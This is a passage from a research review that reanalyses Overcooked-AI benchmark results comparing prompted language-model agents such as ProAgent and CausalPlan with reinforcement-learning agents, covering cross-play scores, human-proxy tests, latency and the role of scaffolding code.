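The planner's calculation was practical in only two kitchens, but in both, a pair of planners scored higher than pairs trained by reinforcement learning. Each planner relied on a list of tasks, a path-finder and a partner that followed the same plan, with no language model. Agashe, Fan and Wang based their language model's list of actions on the planner's tasks. Their agent therefore also chooses whole tasks, which may give it some of the same advantage over a network that has to learn every step.

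Later trained agents have also done better than these baselines. The study by Gessler and colleagues, described earlier, used PPO self-play as well, and its matched pairs scored higher in every kitchen:

| Layout | PPO, Agashe and colleagues | PPO, Gessler and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 259 | 173.3 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 167.2 | 278 | 260.0 | 280 |
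| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 214 | 140.0 | 180 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 199 | 180.0 | 200 |
| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 163 | 160.0 | 160 |

GPT-4-turbo no longer leads on any layout against these stronger agents, although it is only three points behind in Counter Circuit. GPT-4 effectively ties with them in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the scores are within three points of each other. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the trained pairs beat GPT-4 by 39 and 34 points, or nearly two soups per game.

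The comparison needs some caution because the two groups used different code. The reward is fairly standard, and *MARS-RA* (2026) and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) both use the five kitchens and award 20 points per soup, although the latter uses JaxMARL, a newer implementation. Episode length varies more, and games in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) last only 200 steps. Small differences in how an implementation handles movement or starting positions can also affect scores, especially in Cramped Room, where a pair could make two more soups by saving a few steps on each one.

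Differences in code are unlikely to explain all of the newer trained agents' improvement over the original PPO agents in Asymmetric Advantages, because GPT-4 scored 280 there in the same comparison that gave PPO 167.2. Code differences are a more serious concern in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where neither language model matched the stronger trained pairs. However, the original PPO agents also beat GPT-4-turbo in both layouts and GPT-4 in Coordination Ring, so only the trained agents' lead over GPT-4 in Cramped Room depends on the newer scores.

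The results for pairs of the same kind support a narrower claim than the paper's. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo played competently without practice, and GPT-4 scored about as high as well-trained agents on layouts where the main problem was dividing the work. Trained agents scored higher on layouts where the players had to coordinate their movements closely.

Language models may also be able to score higher than these results show. The models tested all date from 2023 or 2024, and pairs using the same scaffold scored between 33 and 173 points in Cramped Room, depending on the model, so a current model could score very differently. But newer models did not always score higher in these tests. GPT-4o came out after GPT-4-turbo, yet its pairs scored lower in four kitchens and the same in the fifth.

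## Scores with unfamiliar trained partners, layout by layout

Three studies tested prompted and trained agents with the same cross-play test in all five standard kitchens. The prompted agents scored clearly higher in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, they matched or trailed the best trained agent. The results conflict in Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination, the result depends on which half of the kitchen the prompted agent works in.

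### The three tests

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested ProAgent, running on GPT-3.5, with five trained agents: self-play, PBT, FCP, MEP and COLE. They ran five games for each of the 36 possible pairings, counting each seating separately and including each agent paired with itself. Their table gives each agent's average score "playing with all others", with separate averages for Player 0 and Player 1.

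In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues downloaded the same five trained agents from ProAgent's code repository and tested them with CausalPlan, which uses recorded play to correct a language model's choices. They used Llama-70B and ran each test three times for 400 steps. They also published Llama-70B's scores as Player 1 without the correction. Those scores are a second test of prompting alone, because the uncorrected version is ProAgent's scaffold with a different language model.

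The 2026 study of Co-π-tree, by a different team of Zhang and colleagues, retested ProAgent and CausalPlan instead of copying the published scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, ProAgent scored 256.7 as Player 0, up from 228.7 in 2023. The researchers also added a behaviour-cloned model of human play as a partner. They used GPT-4o to write their own agent's policy but did not name the language model that ran ProAgent or CausalPlan, so the 2023 and 2026 results for ProAgent may come from different models.

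The table below gives each prompted agent's lead over the trained agent that scored highest in the same kitchen and position. Leads are in points, with soups per game in brackets. A minus sign means the trained agent was ahead.

| Layout and position | ProAgent, 2023 | CausalPlan, 2025 | ProAgent, 2026 | CausalPlan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, Player 0 | +1 (0.1) | −28 (−1.4) | −5 (−0.2) | −1 (−0.1) |
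| Cramped Room, Player 1 | −2 (−0.1) | −15 (−0.7) | −2 (−0.1) | 0 (0) |
| Asymmetric Advantages, Player 0 | +27 (1.4) | +53 (2.7) | +69 (3.5) | +63 (3.1) |
| Asymmetric Advantages, Player 1 | +46 (2.3) | +72 (3.6) | +38 (1.9) | +39 (1.9) |
| Coordination Ring, Player 0 | +7 (0.3) | −11 (−0.5) | −1 (−0.1) | +4 (0.2) |
| Coordination Ring, Player 1 | +24 (1.2) | +3 (0.1) | −1 (0) | +8 (0.4) |
| Forced Coordination, Player 0 | +5 (0.3) | +12 (0.6) | 0 (0) | +8 (0.4) |
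| Forced Coordination, Player 1 | −31 (−1.5) | −23 (−1.1) | −28 (−1.4) | −27 (−1.3) |
| Counter Circuit, Player 0 | +31 (1.5) | +17 (0.9) | +23 (1.2) | +24 (1.2) |
| Counter Circuit, Player 1 | +28 (1.4) | +27 (1.3) | +20 (1.0) | +19 (0.9) |

This is a demanding standard, because the best trained agent changes from row to row. In the 2023 results it is FCP in Cramped Room, COLE in Counter Circuit and PBT in one half of Forced Coordination. COLE is the best single training method across all the kitchens. Averaged over all ten rows, ProAgent scored 154 points to COLE's 130 in 2023, and 142 to COLE's 119 in 2026. ProAgent's lead over COLE is therefore a little more than one soup per game in both tests.

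The three tests are not fully independent. The 2025 study used the saved networks from 2023, and the 2026 study also used public saved agents where it could, so a lead that appears in every column may be over the same few networks. None of the tables includes CECP or the other trained agents published since 2023.

### Different partners for different agents

Each agent in these tables played with a different set of partners, which makes the averages harder to compare. In the 2023 and 2025 tests, the prompted agent played with the five trained agents, while each trained agent played with the other four and the prompted agent. If the prompted agent is a good partner, it raises the trained agents' averages but not its own.

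The 2025 results contain enough information to remove this effect. Let A₁ to A₅ be the trained agents' averages as Player 0, and let C be CausalPlan's average as Player 1. The five averages together cover 25 pairings, of which 20 contain two trained agents and five contain CausalPlan. The average score of two different trained agents is then

T = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅ − C) / 4.

For Counter Circuit, this gives (62.7 + 56.0 + 64.0 + 33.3 + 96.0 − 112.0) / 4 = 50.0. The same calculation from the other seat should give the same answer, and it does. The results for all five kitchens are:

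| Layout | Two different trained agents | CausalPlan with a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 171 | 173 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 156 | 259 |
| Coordination Ring | 137 | 157 |
| Forced Coordination | about 30 | 54 |
| Counter Circuit | 50 | 113 |

In Counter Circuit, replacing one of two trained agents with CausalPlan more than doubles the team's score. In Asymmetric Advantages, the team delivers five more soups with the same change. These gains are over the average trained agent, and the best one does better. But the published leads over the best one are probably too small as well, because its average includes games with CausalPlan. As Player 0 in Asymmetric Advantages, COLE averaged 197.3, 53 points less than CausalPlan. If COLE's games with CausalPlan scored about 267, CausalPlan's average as Player 1, then COLE averaged only 180 with its four trained partners, and CausalPlan's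 lead would be 71 points.

The 2026 test has the opposite problem. Its trained agents never played with a prompted agent. ProAgent played with all six trained agents, while each trained agent played only with the other five. COLE, for instance, was never paired with itself, so the comparison favours ProAgent if COLE is an unusually good partner.

The effect is too small to explain the result in Counter Circuit, where ProAgent averaged 108.3 as Player 0 and COLE averaged 85.0. If ProAgent had also averaged 85.0 with the five partners other than COLE, its games with COLE would have had to average 225 points, or more than 11 soups. Even the well-trained matched pairs of Gessler and colleagues averaged 163 in that kitchen.

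The 2023 table also has an unexplained inconsistency. Every game has one Player 0 and one Player 1, so the six averages for Player 0 should add up to the same total as the six for Player 1. In three kitchens the totals are within three points of each other, but in Asymmetric Advantages they are 1,137 and 1,077, and in Forced Coordination they are 164 and 252. The averages in each of these last two kitchens cannot all come from the same complete set of games. Later tests found similar leads and deficits in those two kitchens, so the error probably doesn't explain ProAgent's results.

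### How certain the leads are

The papers are also inconsistent about what the number after "±" means. The caption of the 2023 table labels it the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true average. The text of the same paper mentions the "standard variation" of the scores, presumably the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results differ.

The caption is almost certainly wrong to call the ± values standard errors. MEP scored 155.7 ± 63.9 as Player 0 in Asymmetric Advantages. Over 25 games, five with each of five partners, a standard error of 63.9 would mean a standard deviation of about 320. Scores cannot fall below zero, so an average of 156 with that much variation would require some games of more than 800 points. Two pots that never stopped cooking could produce only 40 soups in 400 steps, worth 800 points, and real teams score far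 less than that.

If the ± values are standard deviations, the uncertainty depends on whether games or partners count as separate observations. In Counter Circuit, ProAgent scored 126.3 ± 32.3 as Player 0 and COLE scored 95.5 ± 25.2. If all 25 games count separately, ProAgent's lead of 31 points is nearly four times its standard error. But games with the same partner tend to have similar scores. If only the five partners count, the lead is about 1.7 times its standard error, which chance could produce fairly easily. Comparing the two agents partner by partner would be more precise, but it requires scores for each partner, which the averages don't show.

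The spreads in the 2025 study are much smaller, for instance 113.3 ± 8.3 for CausalPlan as Player 0 in Counter Circuit. This is probably mainly because Nguyen and colleagues averaged over the partners before comparing the three runs, which removes differences between partners from the spread. They call the spread a standard deviation in one caption and a variance in another. The 2026 table gives standard deviations about as large as those from 2023.

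So no single lead in the 2023 table is conclusive. The evidence for Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit is stronger because the prompted agents lead in both positions in every test, so luck in individual games is an unlikely explanation, at least with these trained agents. The tests are weaker evidence of how the prompted agents would do with new partners, because almost all the partners come from the same five training methods.

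### Asymmetric Advantages: a clear lead over weak opponents

In 2023, ProAgent outscored the best trained agent by 27 points as Player 0 and 46 as Player 1. In 2026, its leads were 69 and 38 points. CausalPlan's leads are similar in size. Llama-70B without CausalPlan's correction scored 248.0 as Player 1, 53 points more than the best trained agent in the 2025 test. Prompting alone is therefore enough for at least two language models to outscore the best trained agent in this kitchen.

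Nguyen and colleagues overstate CausalPlan's lead. They claim a 63% lead over the next best agent, but in their table CausalPlan scores 258.7 and COLE 185.3, a lead of about 40%. In their detailed results, only the comparison with MEP as Player 0, the weakest trained agent in that position, gives a lead of about 63%.

The Co-π-tree study attributes its agent's large gains here and in Counter Circuit to "stable role specialization", meaning that each player keeps to the job that suits their side of the map. A related explanation is that ProAgent uses both pots, while some self-play agents use only one. If its partner neglects one pot, an agent that checks both could add several soups to the team's total.

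None of the three studies tested either explanation. A simple test would be to count the soups from each pot and record which player added the onions, much as the PopGen researchers counted events in their own kitchen. It would also help to measure ProAgent's score when its partner does nothing. Either player can make soup alone in this kitchen, so a high team score may come from one good player, with little coordination.

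Practice with varied partners does not seem to matter much here. The self-play agent, which trained without varied partners, was the best trained agent as Player 1 in both later tests, scoring 194.7 in 2025 and 190.0 in 2026. If unfamiliar conventions were the main problem, FCP, MEP and COLE should have done better than self-play.

The trained agents in these tests probably just play badly in this kitchen. The self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues averaged 278 points with partners from separate training runs, more than ProAgent or CausalPlan scored in any of the three tests. The comparison is rough because the code was different and the partners were trained by the same method as the agents. But it shows that trained agents can work well with unfamiliar partners in this kitchen. The prompted agents' largest lead is therefore weak evidence that prompting is better than training in general.

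### Counter Circuit: a smaller lead with a less certain cause

ProAgent led by 31 and 28 points in 2023 and by 23 and 20 points in 2026, a difference of one to one and a half soups per game. COLE scored highest among the trained agents every time, including in the 2025 test of CausalPlan.

The trained agents did badly when paired with one another. By the calculation above, teams of two different trained agents averaged 50 points in the 2025 test. One competent person could score about 60 alone, judging by the cut-off that Carroll and colleagues used, and most of these teams would have scored higher if one player had done nothing.

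One plausible reason a prompted agent helps is that it chooses better tasks, perhaps including the hand-over across the central counter. The Co-π-tree researchers say that high scores in this kitchen often require players to leave items on the counter for each other, but they do not report how often any agent did so. ProAgent is also poorly equipped to plan a hand-over, because the published examples of its prompts do not include the players' positions.

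The other reason is that ProAgent's controller clears traffic jams by rerouting around a blocked path or moving at random. In a narrow ring, a single deadlock can stall a team for the rest of the game, so clearing jams could raise scores a lot. Zhang and colleagues did not test ProAgent in this kitchen without the rerouting or the random moves, or give a trained agent the same help.

Llama-70B's results suggest that better task choices matter as well as the controller. Even with ProAgent's scaffold, the model scored 89.3 as Player 1 without CausalPlan's correction, only four points more than COLE. With the correction, it scored 112.0. This evidence is limited because the uncorrected score has a stated spread of 32.3 points.

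The prompted agents' advantage here may also shrink in comparison with stronger trained agents. In the second experiment by Gessler and colleagues, separately trained agents averaged 140 when paired with one another in this kitchen. ProAgent's best average with trained partners is 128.5, but nobody has put the two kinds of agent in the same game.

### Cramped Room: level with FCP at best

In Cramped Room, the average scores of ProAgent and FCP never differed by more than five points, a quarter of the value of one soup. FCP was slightly ahead in three of the four comparisons. Each average comes from only 25 to 30 games, so these differences are too small to rank the two agents.

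The other results favour FCP. CausalPlan scored 28 and 15 points below it in the 2025 test, although it matched it in 2026. Llama-70B without the correction scored 144.0 as Player 1, against 193.3 for FCP, a gap of about two and a half soups. An agent built on ProAgent's scaffold can therefore do much worse than the best trained agent, even in the simplest kitchen.

In Cramped Room, the causal correction raised scores by an average of 21% across the four language models, more than in any other kitchen. It added 35 points for Llama-70B, but CausalPlan still scored lower than FCP. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this weak result to the simplicity of the task, which they say does not require causal knowledge, but the size of the gains is evidence against that explanation.

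A more likely explanation is movement, as with the matched pairs in this room. FCP learned its individual steps in this room, whereas ProAgent and CausalPlan use a general path-finder to choose theirs. Researchers could test this by counting the steps each agent loses to blocked squares, but the three studies do not report those counts.

### Coordination Ring: a lead that did not last

ProAgent led by 7 points as Player 0 and 24 as Player 1 in 2023, but trailed by about one point in each position in 2026. CausalPlan's results in the two later tests range from 11 points behind to 8 points ahead.

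ProAgent's score fell between the two tests, from 175.3 to 151.0 as Player 0 and from 183.0 to 143.3 as Player 1. The best trained agents' scores fell by only 15 to 17 points. One possible cause is the partner added for the second test, a copy of human play that scored badly in this kitchen. But it cannot explain the whole fall. If ProAgent had still averaged 183.0 as Player 1 with the five trained partners, it would have needed to average −55 points with the human copy for its overall average to be 143.3. Some of the fall must therefore come from a change in the language model, the code or luck.

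The choice of language model seems to matter. Llama-70B scored 125.3 as Player 1, 29 points behind the best trained agent in that test, but scored 157.3 with CausalPlan's correction, three points ahead. ProAgent's lead in 2023 therefore looks specific to one model and one set of games, and prompted and trained agents seem about level.

Practice with varied partners made a large difference among the trained agents. As Player 0, self-play scored 122.0 in the 2023 test and 103.8 in the 2026 test, while the best varied-partner method in each test scored 168.8 and 152.0, a gap of more than two soups per game both times. Supporters of training would predict this gap in a kitchen where partners may walk in opposite directions. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the players cannot meet, the same methods had no consistent advantage over self-play.

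The controller chooses which way the prompted agents travel round the loop. When a path is blocked, the only other route is the long way round. Nobody has measured how often ProAgent reverses direction in this kitchen, or whether a fixed direction would have worked better.

### Forced Coordination: good at cooking, poor at supplying

As Player 0, ProAgent was five points ahead of FCP in 2023 and level with it, to within half a point, in 2026. As Player 1, it was behind PBT by 31 points in 2023 and 28 in 2026, or about one and a half soups each time.

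The discussion in the ProAgent paper understates the second result. Zhang and colleagues mention only the loss to PBT. In their table, COLE, MEP and FCP are also ahead of ProAgent as Player 1:

| Agent | Score as Player 0 | Score as Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 15.3 | 61.7 |
| COLE | 24.0 | 57.3 |
| MEP | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| FCP | 44.7 | 32.2 |
| ProAgent | 49.7 | 31.0 |
| Self-play | 6.7 | 30.2 |

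FCP's lead of about one point is negligible, but COLE leads by 26. ProAgent falls from first place to fifth when it changes seats. Averaging the two positions would hide this drop, because ProAgent, COLE, PBT and FCP would all score between 38 and 41. CausalPlan's main table does average the two positions, and CausalPlan comes first in this kitchen with 53.9, but as Player 1 it scored only 38.7, behind PBT at 61.3 and COLE at 48.0.

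Player 1 has the onions and dishes on its side and must leave them on the shared counter for Player 0, who cooks and serves. The prompted agents therefore do as well as any trained agent when they cook with what a trained partner supplies, but worse when they supply a trained partner.

The ProAgent paper points to the trained agents' conventions for passing items over particular squares of the counter. These conventions could explain the difference between the seats. A prompted agent that cooks can pick up an onion from any square, so its partner's habits hardly matter, but one that supplies has to put each item where its partner expects it. ProAgent's model cannot do this deliberately, because it does not choose the square. Items that the partner ignores stay on the counter, and with only three shared squares, a few of them can block the supply altogether.

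The Co-π-tree paper attributes its agent's low score as Player 1 (35.6, compared with 62.7 as Player 0) to habits the agent picked up from its practice partner. But ProAgent scored 33.3 as Player 1 in the same test without practising with anyone, and CausalPlan scored 34.5, so these habits are unlikely to be the main cause. A more plausible explanation is that all three agents share a short list of tasks that doesn't let them choose which square to put an item on. This is untested, but researchers could check it by having the controller put each item on the square where the partner last picked one up.

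All of these agents score poorly. None averaged more than 70 points in either seat in the three tests, and two trained agents averaged about 30, or 1.5 soups per game. By comparison, the self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues averaged 138 with partners from separate runs. Scores also vary widely from partner to partner. ProAgent averaged 31.0 as Player 1 with a spread of 33.9, so it probably delivered several soups with some partners and almost none with others. PBT's lead appears in all three tests, but it may depend on how a few particular networks use a counter.

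### The two helping kitchens

Players can depend on each other to pass items across a counter. Agashe and colleagues built their two extra kitchens, Gated Delivery and Locked, to test another kind of dependence, in which a player has to stop their own work to help. In Gated Delivery, they replaced the counters with walls so that a player couldn't put down the soup, open the gate alone and pick the soup up again. In Locked, one player has free access to the gate but benefits from opening it only through the shared score.

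These tests included trained agents, but every team paired two copies of the same agent. Both copies of GPT-4 were told to help, and the two copies of a trained network had learned together when to open the gate.

The study did not pair GPT-4 with the trained agents, so the claim that GPT-4 did better than them in these kitchens does not extend to unfamiliar partners. A trained agent carrying soup might wait at a gate for a signal that only its own copy gives, such as standing on a particular square. GPT-4 might recognise the problem and open the gate anyway, or it might open it too early, since the gate soon closes again.

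## Human-like partners, real people and a clock that does not wait

An agent that works well with other programs may still work badly with people. Three groups have tested language-model agents with human proxies and report that their agents beat most of the trained agents. Tests with real people are rarer, partly because people play in real time and many language models answer too slowly to keep up.

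### Tests with human proxies

Zhang and colleagues paired ProAgent and the five trained agents with five behaviour-cloned models of human play. ProAgent scored highest in four of the five kitchens, and on average it scored over 10% more than the best earlier method. That lead is modest, since 10% of a score of 150 is 15 points, less than one soup is worth.

ProAgent's starting position made little difference to its scores with the human proxies. The trained agents all did better from the left-hand position, especially in asymmetric kitchens. ProAgent's lead over them was particularly large when it played as Player 0 in Forced Coordination, a role in which it cooks what its partner supplies.

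With trained partners in that kitchen, ProAgent ranked first as the cook but fifth as the supplier. If it performs about equally well in both roles with human proxies, its drop as a supplier is probably due to the trained partners. This fits the explanation that trained agents rely on items being placed on particular squares of the counter. A model that copies many different people may be able to pick up onions from a wider range of squares.

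Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with CausalPlan, using Llama-70B as the language model and, again, five human proxies as partners. CausalPlan beat all five trained agents in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and starting position, compared with six of ten when its partners were trained agents.

On average, CausalPlan scored about 32% more than COLE, the strongest of the trained agents, and about 30% more than Llama-70B without the causal correction. The uncorrected model and COLE were therefore roughly level (1.32 / 1.30 ≈ 1.02), and almost all of CausalPlan's lead comes from the correction, which relies on recorded play by a trained agent. This result is better evidence for combining language models with trained agents than for prompting alone.

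The rivals in both studies were again the same saved networks. If those networks are weak, both leads are easier to achieve.

Agashe and colleagues chose different rivals. They compared GPT-4-turbo with two agents designed for human partners: one trained by PPO with a behaviour-cloned model of human play, and HSP, whose practice partners have hidden preferences. Each cell gives the scores with the human proxy from the two starting positions:

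| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a human model | 156 / 164 | 73 / 179 | 126 / 130 | 59 / 77 | 70 / 58 |
| HSP | – | 300 / 217 | 160 / 161 | – | 107 / 107 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 160 / 160 | 180 / 200 | 160 / 140 | 120 / 80 | 140 / 100 |

GPT-4-turbo beats the PPO agent in nine of the ten comparisons, six of them by at least one soup. It leads by 71 and 42 points in Counter Circuit. In Forced Coordination, it leads by 61 points from one position but only three from the other. GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each position, so the three-point lead is not evidence that it plays better there.

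The PPO agent is also fairly easy to beat. Its training method dates from 2019, and it scored only 73 from one position in Asymmetric Advantages. A competent person playing alone could score about 93 on that layout, judging by the cut-off that Carroll and colleagues used.

HSP is a better test. Agashe and colleagues claim that GPT-4-turbo matches or outperforms it on every layout except Asymmetric Advantages. Across the four results in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, GPT-4-turbo averages 135 and HSP averages 134, so it is fair to say that they match on those two layouts. There are no HSP scores for Cramped Room or Forced Coordination.

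In Forced Coordination, neither ProAgent nor CausalPlan averaged more than 70 points from either position with trained partners, whereas GPT-4-turbo scored 120 and 80 with the human proxy. The partner may explain the higher scores, but so may the list of actions, and two games are too few to tell. Agashe and colleagues let the model choose a particular square of the counter, which ProAgent's model cannot do.

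Agashe and colleagues also claim more broadly that language-model agents are robust to unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo averaged 183 points over the five kitchens when paired with a copy of itself and 144 when paired with the human proxy. The loss is about two soups per game, but part of it is probably because the proxy is a weaker cook.

Their results in the card game Hanabi are clearer. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself and roughly the same, 15.0 and 12.0, with two unfamiliar agents trained to give hints that don't depend on private conventions. An agent trained by self-play averaged 23.7 with its own copy but less than half as much, 11.3 and 8.0, with the same two partners. Each average comes from three games, and the comparison does not include a trained agent that had practised with varied partners.

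### Why the lead in Asymmetric Advantages disappears

The prompted agents did best on Asymmetric Advantages when they played with trained partners. With the human proxy as partner, however, the trained agent HSP beat GPT-4-turbo on that layout by 120 points from one position and 17 from the other. The reversal could come from chance, the change of partner or a stronger trained agent in the comparison.

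Chance could easily explain the 17-point difference, which is less than one soup, but it is unlikely to explain the 120-point shortfall, which is six soups. When GPT-4-turbo played with a copy of itself in this kitchen, its scores varied by about one soup from game to game. Scores with a human proxy may vary more, but a shortfall of six soups would still be very unusual.

The human proxy could also have lowered GPT-4-turbo's score. The model scored 260 with a copy of itself and averaged 190 with the proxy. However, HSP scored 300 with a human proxy, so a team with this kind of partner can deliver 15 soups.

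Results from Zhang and colleagues, who developed Co-π-tree, suggest that trained agents do not simply do better with human-like partners in Asymmetric Advantages. They paired a behaviour-cloned model of human play with agents trained by self-play, PBT, FCP, MEP and COLE. In that layout, the teams averaged 150 points with the human model as Player 0 and 83 with it as Player 1, both far below HSP's scores.

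The most likely remaining explanation is the quality of the rival. The HSP scores in the table are the ones Yu and colleagues published for their own agent. The table has gaps because their results with the proxy cover only three of these kitchens. The versions of FCP and MEP they trained did almost as well as HSP in Asymmetric Advantages.

GPT-4-turbo's scores of 180 and 200 in this kitchen are far below those of all three agents in the first position and close to those of FCP and MEP in the second. Both are well above the best scores from earlier papers, so the language model beats older trained agents here but not well-trained ones, whichever of the three methods produced them.

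The comparison's remaining weakness is that ProAgent's lead came from GPT-3.5 in a different scaffold, and nobody has tested ProAgent against the agents that Yu and colleagues trained. In 2023, ProAgent scored about 229 from each position with trained partners. If it scored the same with a human proxy, it would beat HSP from one position and lose to it by more than three soups from the other.

### Tests with real people

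Zhang and colleagues tested Co-π-tree with 20 volunteers from a local university, aged 18 to 30. Almost all were new to Overcooked, so each played at least five practice rounds first. Each volunteer then played two games with every agent, one from each starting position, in the web version of the game that Carroll and colleagues built. The researchers randomised the order of the agents.

The researchers discuss three agents: the full Co-π-tree, a version that ignores its predictions when choosing tasks, and a version with no prediction rules.

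The full agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, followed by the version that ignores its predictions. With trained partners, that version often scored higher than the full agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predictions are less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret. GPT-4o learned mainly from text written by people, so its rules may also describe a person's next move better than a trained agent's.

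In one example, a soup is ready and the agent predicts that the person will deliver it, so the agent starts preparing onions for the next pot. Without the prediction, both players might go for a dish, and one trip would be wasted.

The size of the differences is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues show the scores as box plots without listing the averages. They describe the full agent as stronger in most comparisons. They assigned the volunteers to different kitchens but do not state how many played in each. If the 20 volunteers were split evenly, four to a kitchen, an exact version of their statistical test could not reach the usual significance threshold after correction for two comparisons, so at least some people probably played in several kitchens.

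The test also treats the scores for two agents as coming from separate groups of people, although the same volunteers played with both. A skilled player tends to score well with any agent. Comparing each person's score with one agent to their score with the other would have removed this variation in skill and made better use of a small sample.

The study supports using predictions with human partners, but it doesn't show whether people do better with Co-π-tree than with a trained agent. Zhang and colleagues discuss no scores for people playing with FCP or any other trained agent, and they report no ratings from the volunteers. Ratings would be useful because people can score well with a partner they find frustrating. The larger tests of FCP and CECP with people asked participants what they thought of their partners.

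The researchers left ProAgent out of the study because its repeated queries to a language model made it too slow for the web game. The study therefore can't show whether ProAgent, which has the best-known results of any prompted agent in Overcooked-AI, keeps its lead when it plays with people instead of human proxies.

*Large Language Models and Video Games* (Sweetser, 2024) reviews an earlier experiment in which Guan and colleagues used a language model to write a plan for both players, so that the person and the artificial agent would each know their tasks. The method outperformed existing learning-based approaches, both with a human proxy and with real people.

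However, that experiment did not measure zero-shot coordination, because the person had a shared plan to follow. The trained agents might also have scored higher if their human partners had received a plan.

### How much time the language models take

In most published tests, the game advances only when both players have chosen an action, so a language model can take ten seconds to decide without losing any game time. Human proxies wait however long the model takes, so even the tests with human-like partners measure how well a model plays with unlimited time.

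Nguyen and colleagues measured how long their agents needed for a game of 400 steps on Nvidia H100 processors:

| Language model | Minutes per game, alone | Minutes per game, with CausalPlan | Average seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B and Llama-8B | 5 | 15 | 0.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 16 | 41 | 2.4 / 6.2 |
| Llama-70B | 40 | 68 | 6.0 / 10.2 |

The CausalPlan paper describes the method's extra time as reasonable given the better play. That is true for a simulation, where a slow agent only delays the results. In a live game running at five steps per second, 400 steps would last 80 seconds. Even the fastest of these agents takes nearly four times as long, and Llama-70B without CausalPlan takes 30 times as long.

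None of these studies measured how many points an agent loses when the game no longer pauses while it chooses a task, but a rough estimate of the delay is possible. If the agent starts a new task every eight steps in the version that pauses, it makes 50 choices per game. On that assumption, each choice takes Llama-8B six seconds and Llama-70B 48 seconds. At five steps per second, the live game would advance 30 steps while Llama-8B chooses and 240 steps while Llama-70B chooses.

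If the player stands still while the model decides, Llama-8B needs 38 steps for each task and completes ten in a 400-step game. One player working alone needs nine tasks to make a soup: fetching three onions, putting each one in the pot, picking up a dish, filling it and delivering the soup. Llama-8B could therefore make one soup. Llama-70B would complete a single task, such as picking up an onion, and the game would end while it was making its second decision.

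This would reverse the ranking of the two models. In Cramped Room with trained partners, Llama-70B scored 144 and Llama-8B scored 111 when the game waited for their moves. In a live game, the smaller model would contribute more, although a good human partner might do better alone than with either model. Faster hardware and software would shorten the delays, so the calculation applies only to these agents as Nguyen and colleagues ran them.

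A trained network is small enough to choose an action at every step. If someone moves into its path, it can react on the next step, while a language model may still be working from a description of where that person stood several seconds ago.

Waiting should also lower the score more in some kitchens than in others. In Asymmetric Advantages, a slow player doesn't get in anyone's way, and the partner can keep making soup alone. In Coordination Ring, a player who stops to wait can block the only path. In Forced Coordination, neither player can finish a soup without the other, so the slower one limits the whole team. A live test could therefore change which kitchens prompted agents do best in, as well as their scores.

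### Sharing the work between a slow part and a fast part

The controllers in ProAgent and the LLM-Coordination agents do some of the work that must be done quickly, so the model doesn't have to run at every step. But the player is still idle if it finishes a task before the model has chosen the next one.

An agent could save time by choosing the next task while the player is still carrying out the current one. Let d be the number of game steps that pass while the model decides, and e the number of steps needed to carry out a task. The time per task is then

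- d + e if the player waits for each decision;
- the larger of d and e if the model decides during the previous task.

With Llama-8B in the example above, d is 30 and e is 8. Deciding in advance reduces the time per task from 38 steps to 30, which raises the total from 10 tasks to 13. With a model that answers in one second, d is only 5, so the time per task falls from 13 steps to 8 and the player never has to wait. Dividing the work this way helps most when the model is fairly quick.

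Deciding early also means using older information. For example, the model may decide to fetch the last onion for a pot just before the partner adds one. The fast part of the agent therefore needs to detect when a plan no longer makes sense, and either drop it or query the model again. BayesBeliefAgent's interruptions do this, but its published tests evaluate the quality of its plans, not how well it keeps up in real time.

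Liu and colleagues' Hierarchical Language Agent (2024) is designed for real-time play with people. According to Zhang and colleagues, it interprets the human player's messages, keeps track of the conversation and turns commands into *macro actions*, which are whole tasks instead of single steps. As with ProAgent's skills, one decision by the language part can then cover several steps.

The game is a modified cooking game, not standard Overcooked-AI. Players chop and combine several ingredients, deal with fires and talk through a chat window. Orders expire if players take too long, so slow decisions can directly reduce the score.

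Sweetser reports that the agent cooperated better, responded faster and communicated more consistently than the baseline agents, but does not identify those baselines. The result supports the agent's design but does not show that the agent beats those trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because its chat channel and different game would have made the scores hard to interpret. Chat lets a person ask for a plate, so their partner doesn't need to infer that they want one.

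Another way to speed up an agent is to have the language model write less before it answers, but this can make its choices worse. In a small test in Cramped Room, Zhang and colleagues found that ProAgent scored 184 when the model wrote an analysis of the scene first and 100 when it chose a skill directly, a difference of about four soups per game.

Co-π-tree avoids this trade-off by having GPT-4o do all the reasoning before the game. The finished rules run fast enough that testing them with volunteers was practical. But they stay fixed during play, so if a person does something the rules don't cover, the agent can't query GPT-4o for a new plan. ProAgent could query its model, but its partner would have to wait.

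## How much is due to the language model and how much to the code around it

Most published tests compare a neural network that plays the game unaided with a language model helped by a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary code that describes the kitchen in words, rules out impossible actions and finds routes. Some of a language-model agent's score may therefore come from this code, and a simple program inside the same scaffold might have scored just as well.

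### What the code contributes

The table compares how the agents deal with each part of the game:

| Part of the game | ProAgent | LLM-Coordination agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | The controller handles them | Code computes them for the prompt | Learns them from grids |
| Impossible actions | Code detects them, and the model chooses again | Code leaves them off the list | Learns to avoid them |
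| Routes | Path-finder | Path-finder | Learns every step |
| Deadlocks | A new route or random moves | A new query or a fixed rule (2023 version) | Learns a way out or stays stuck |
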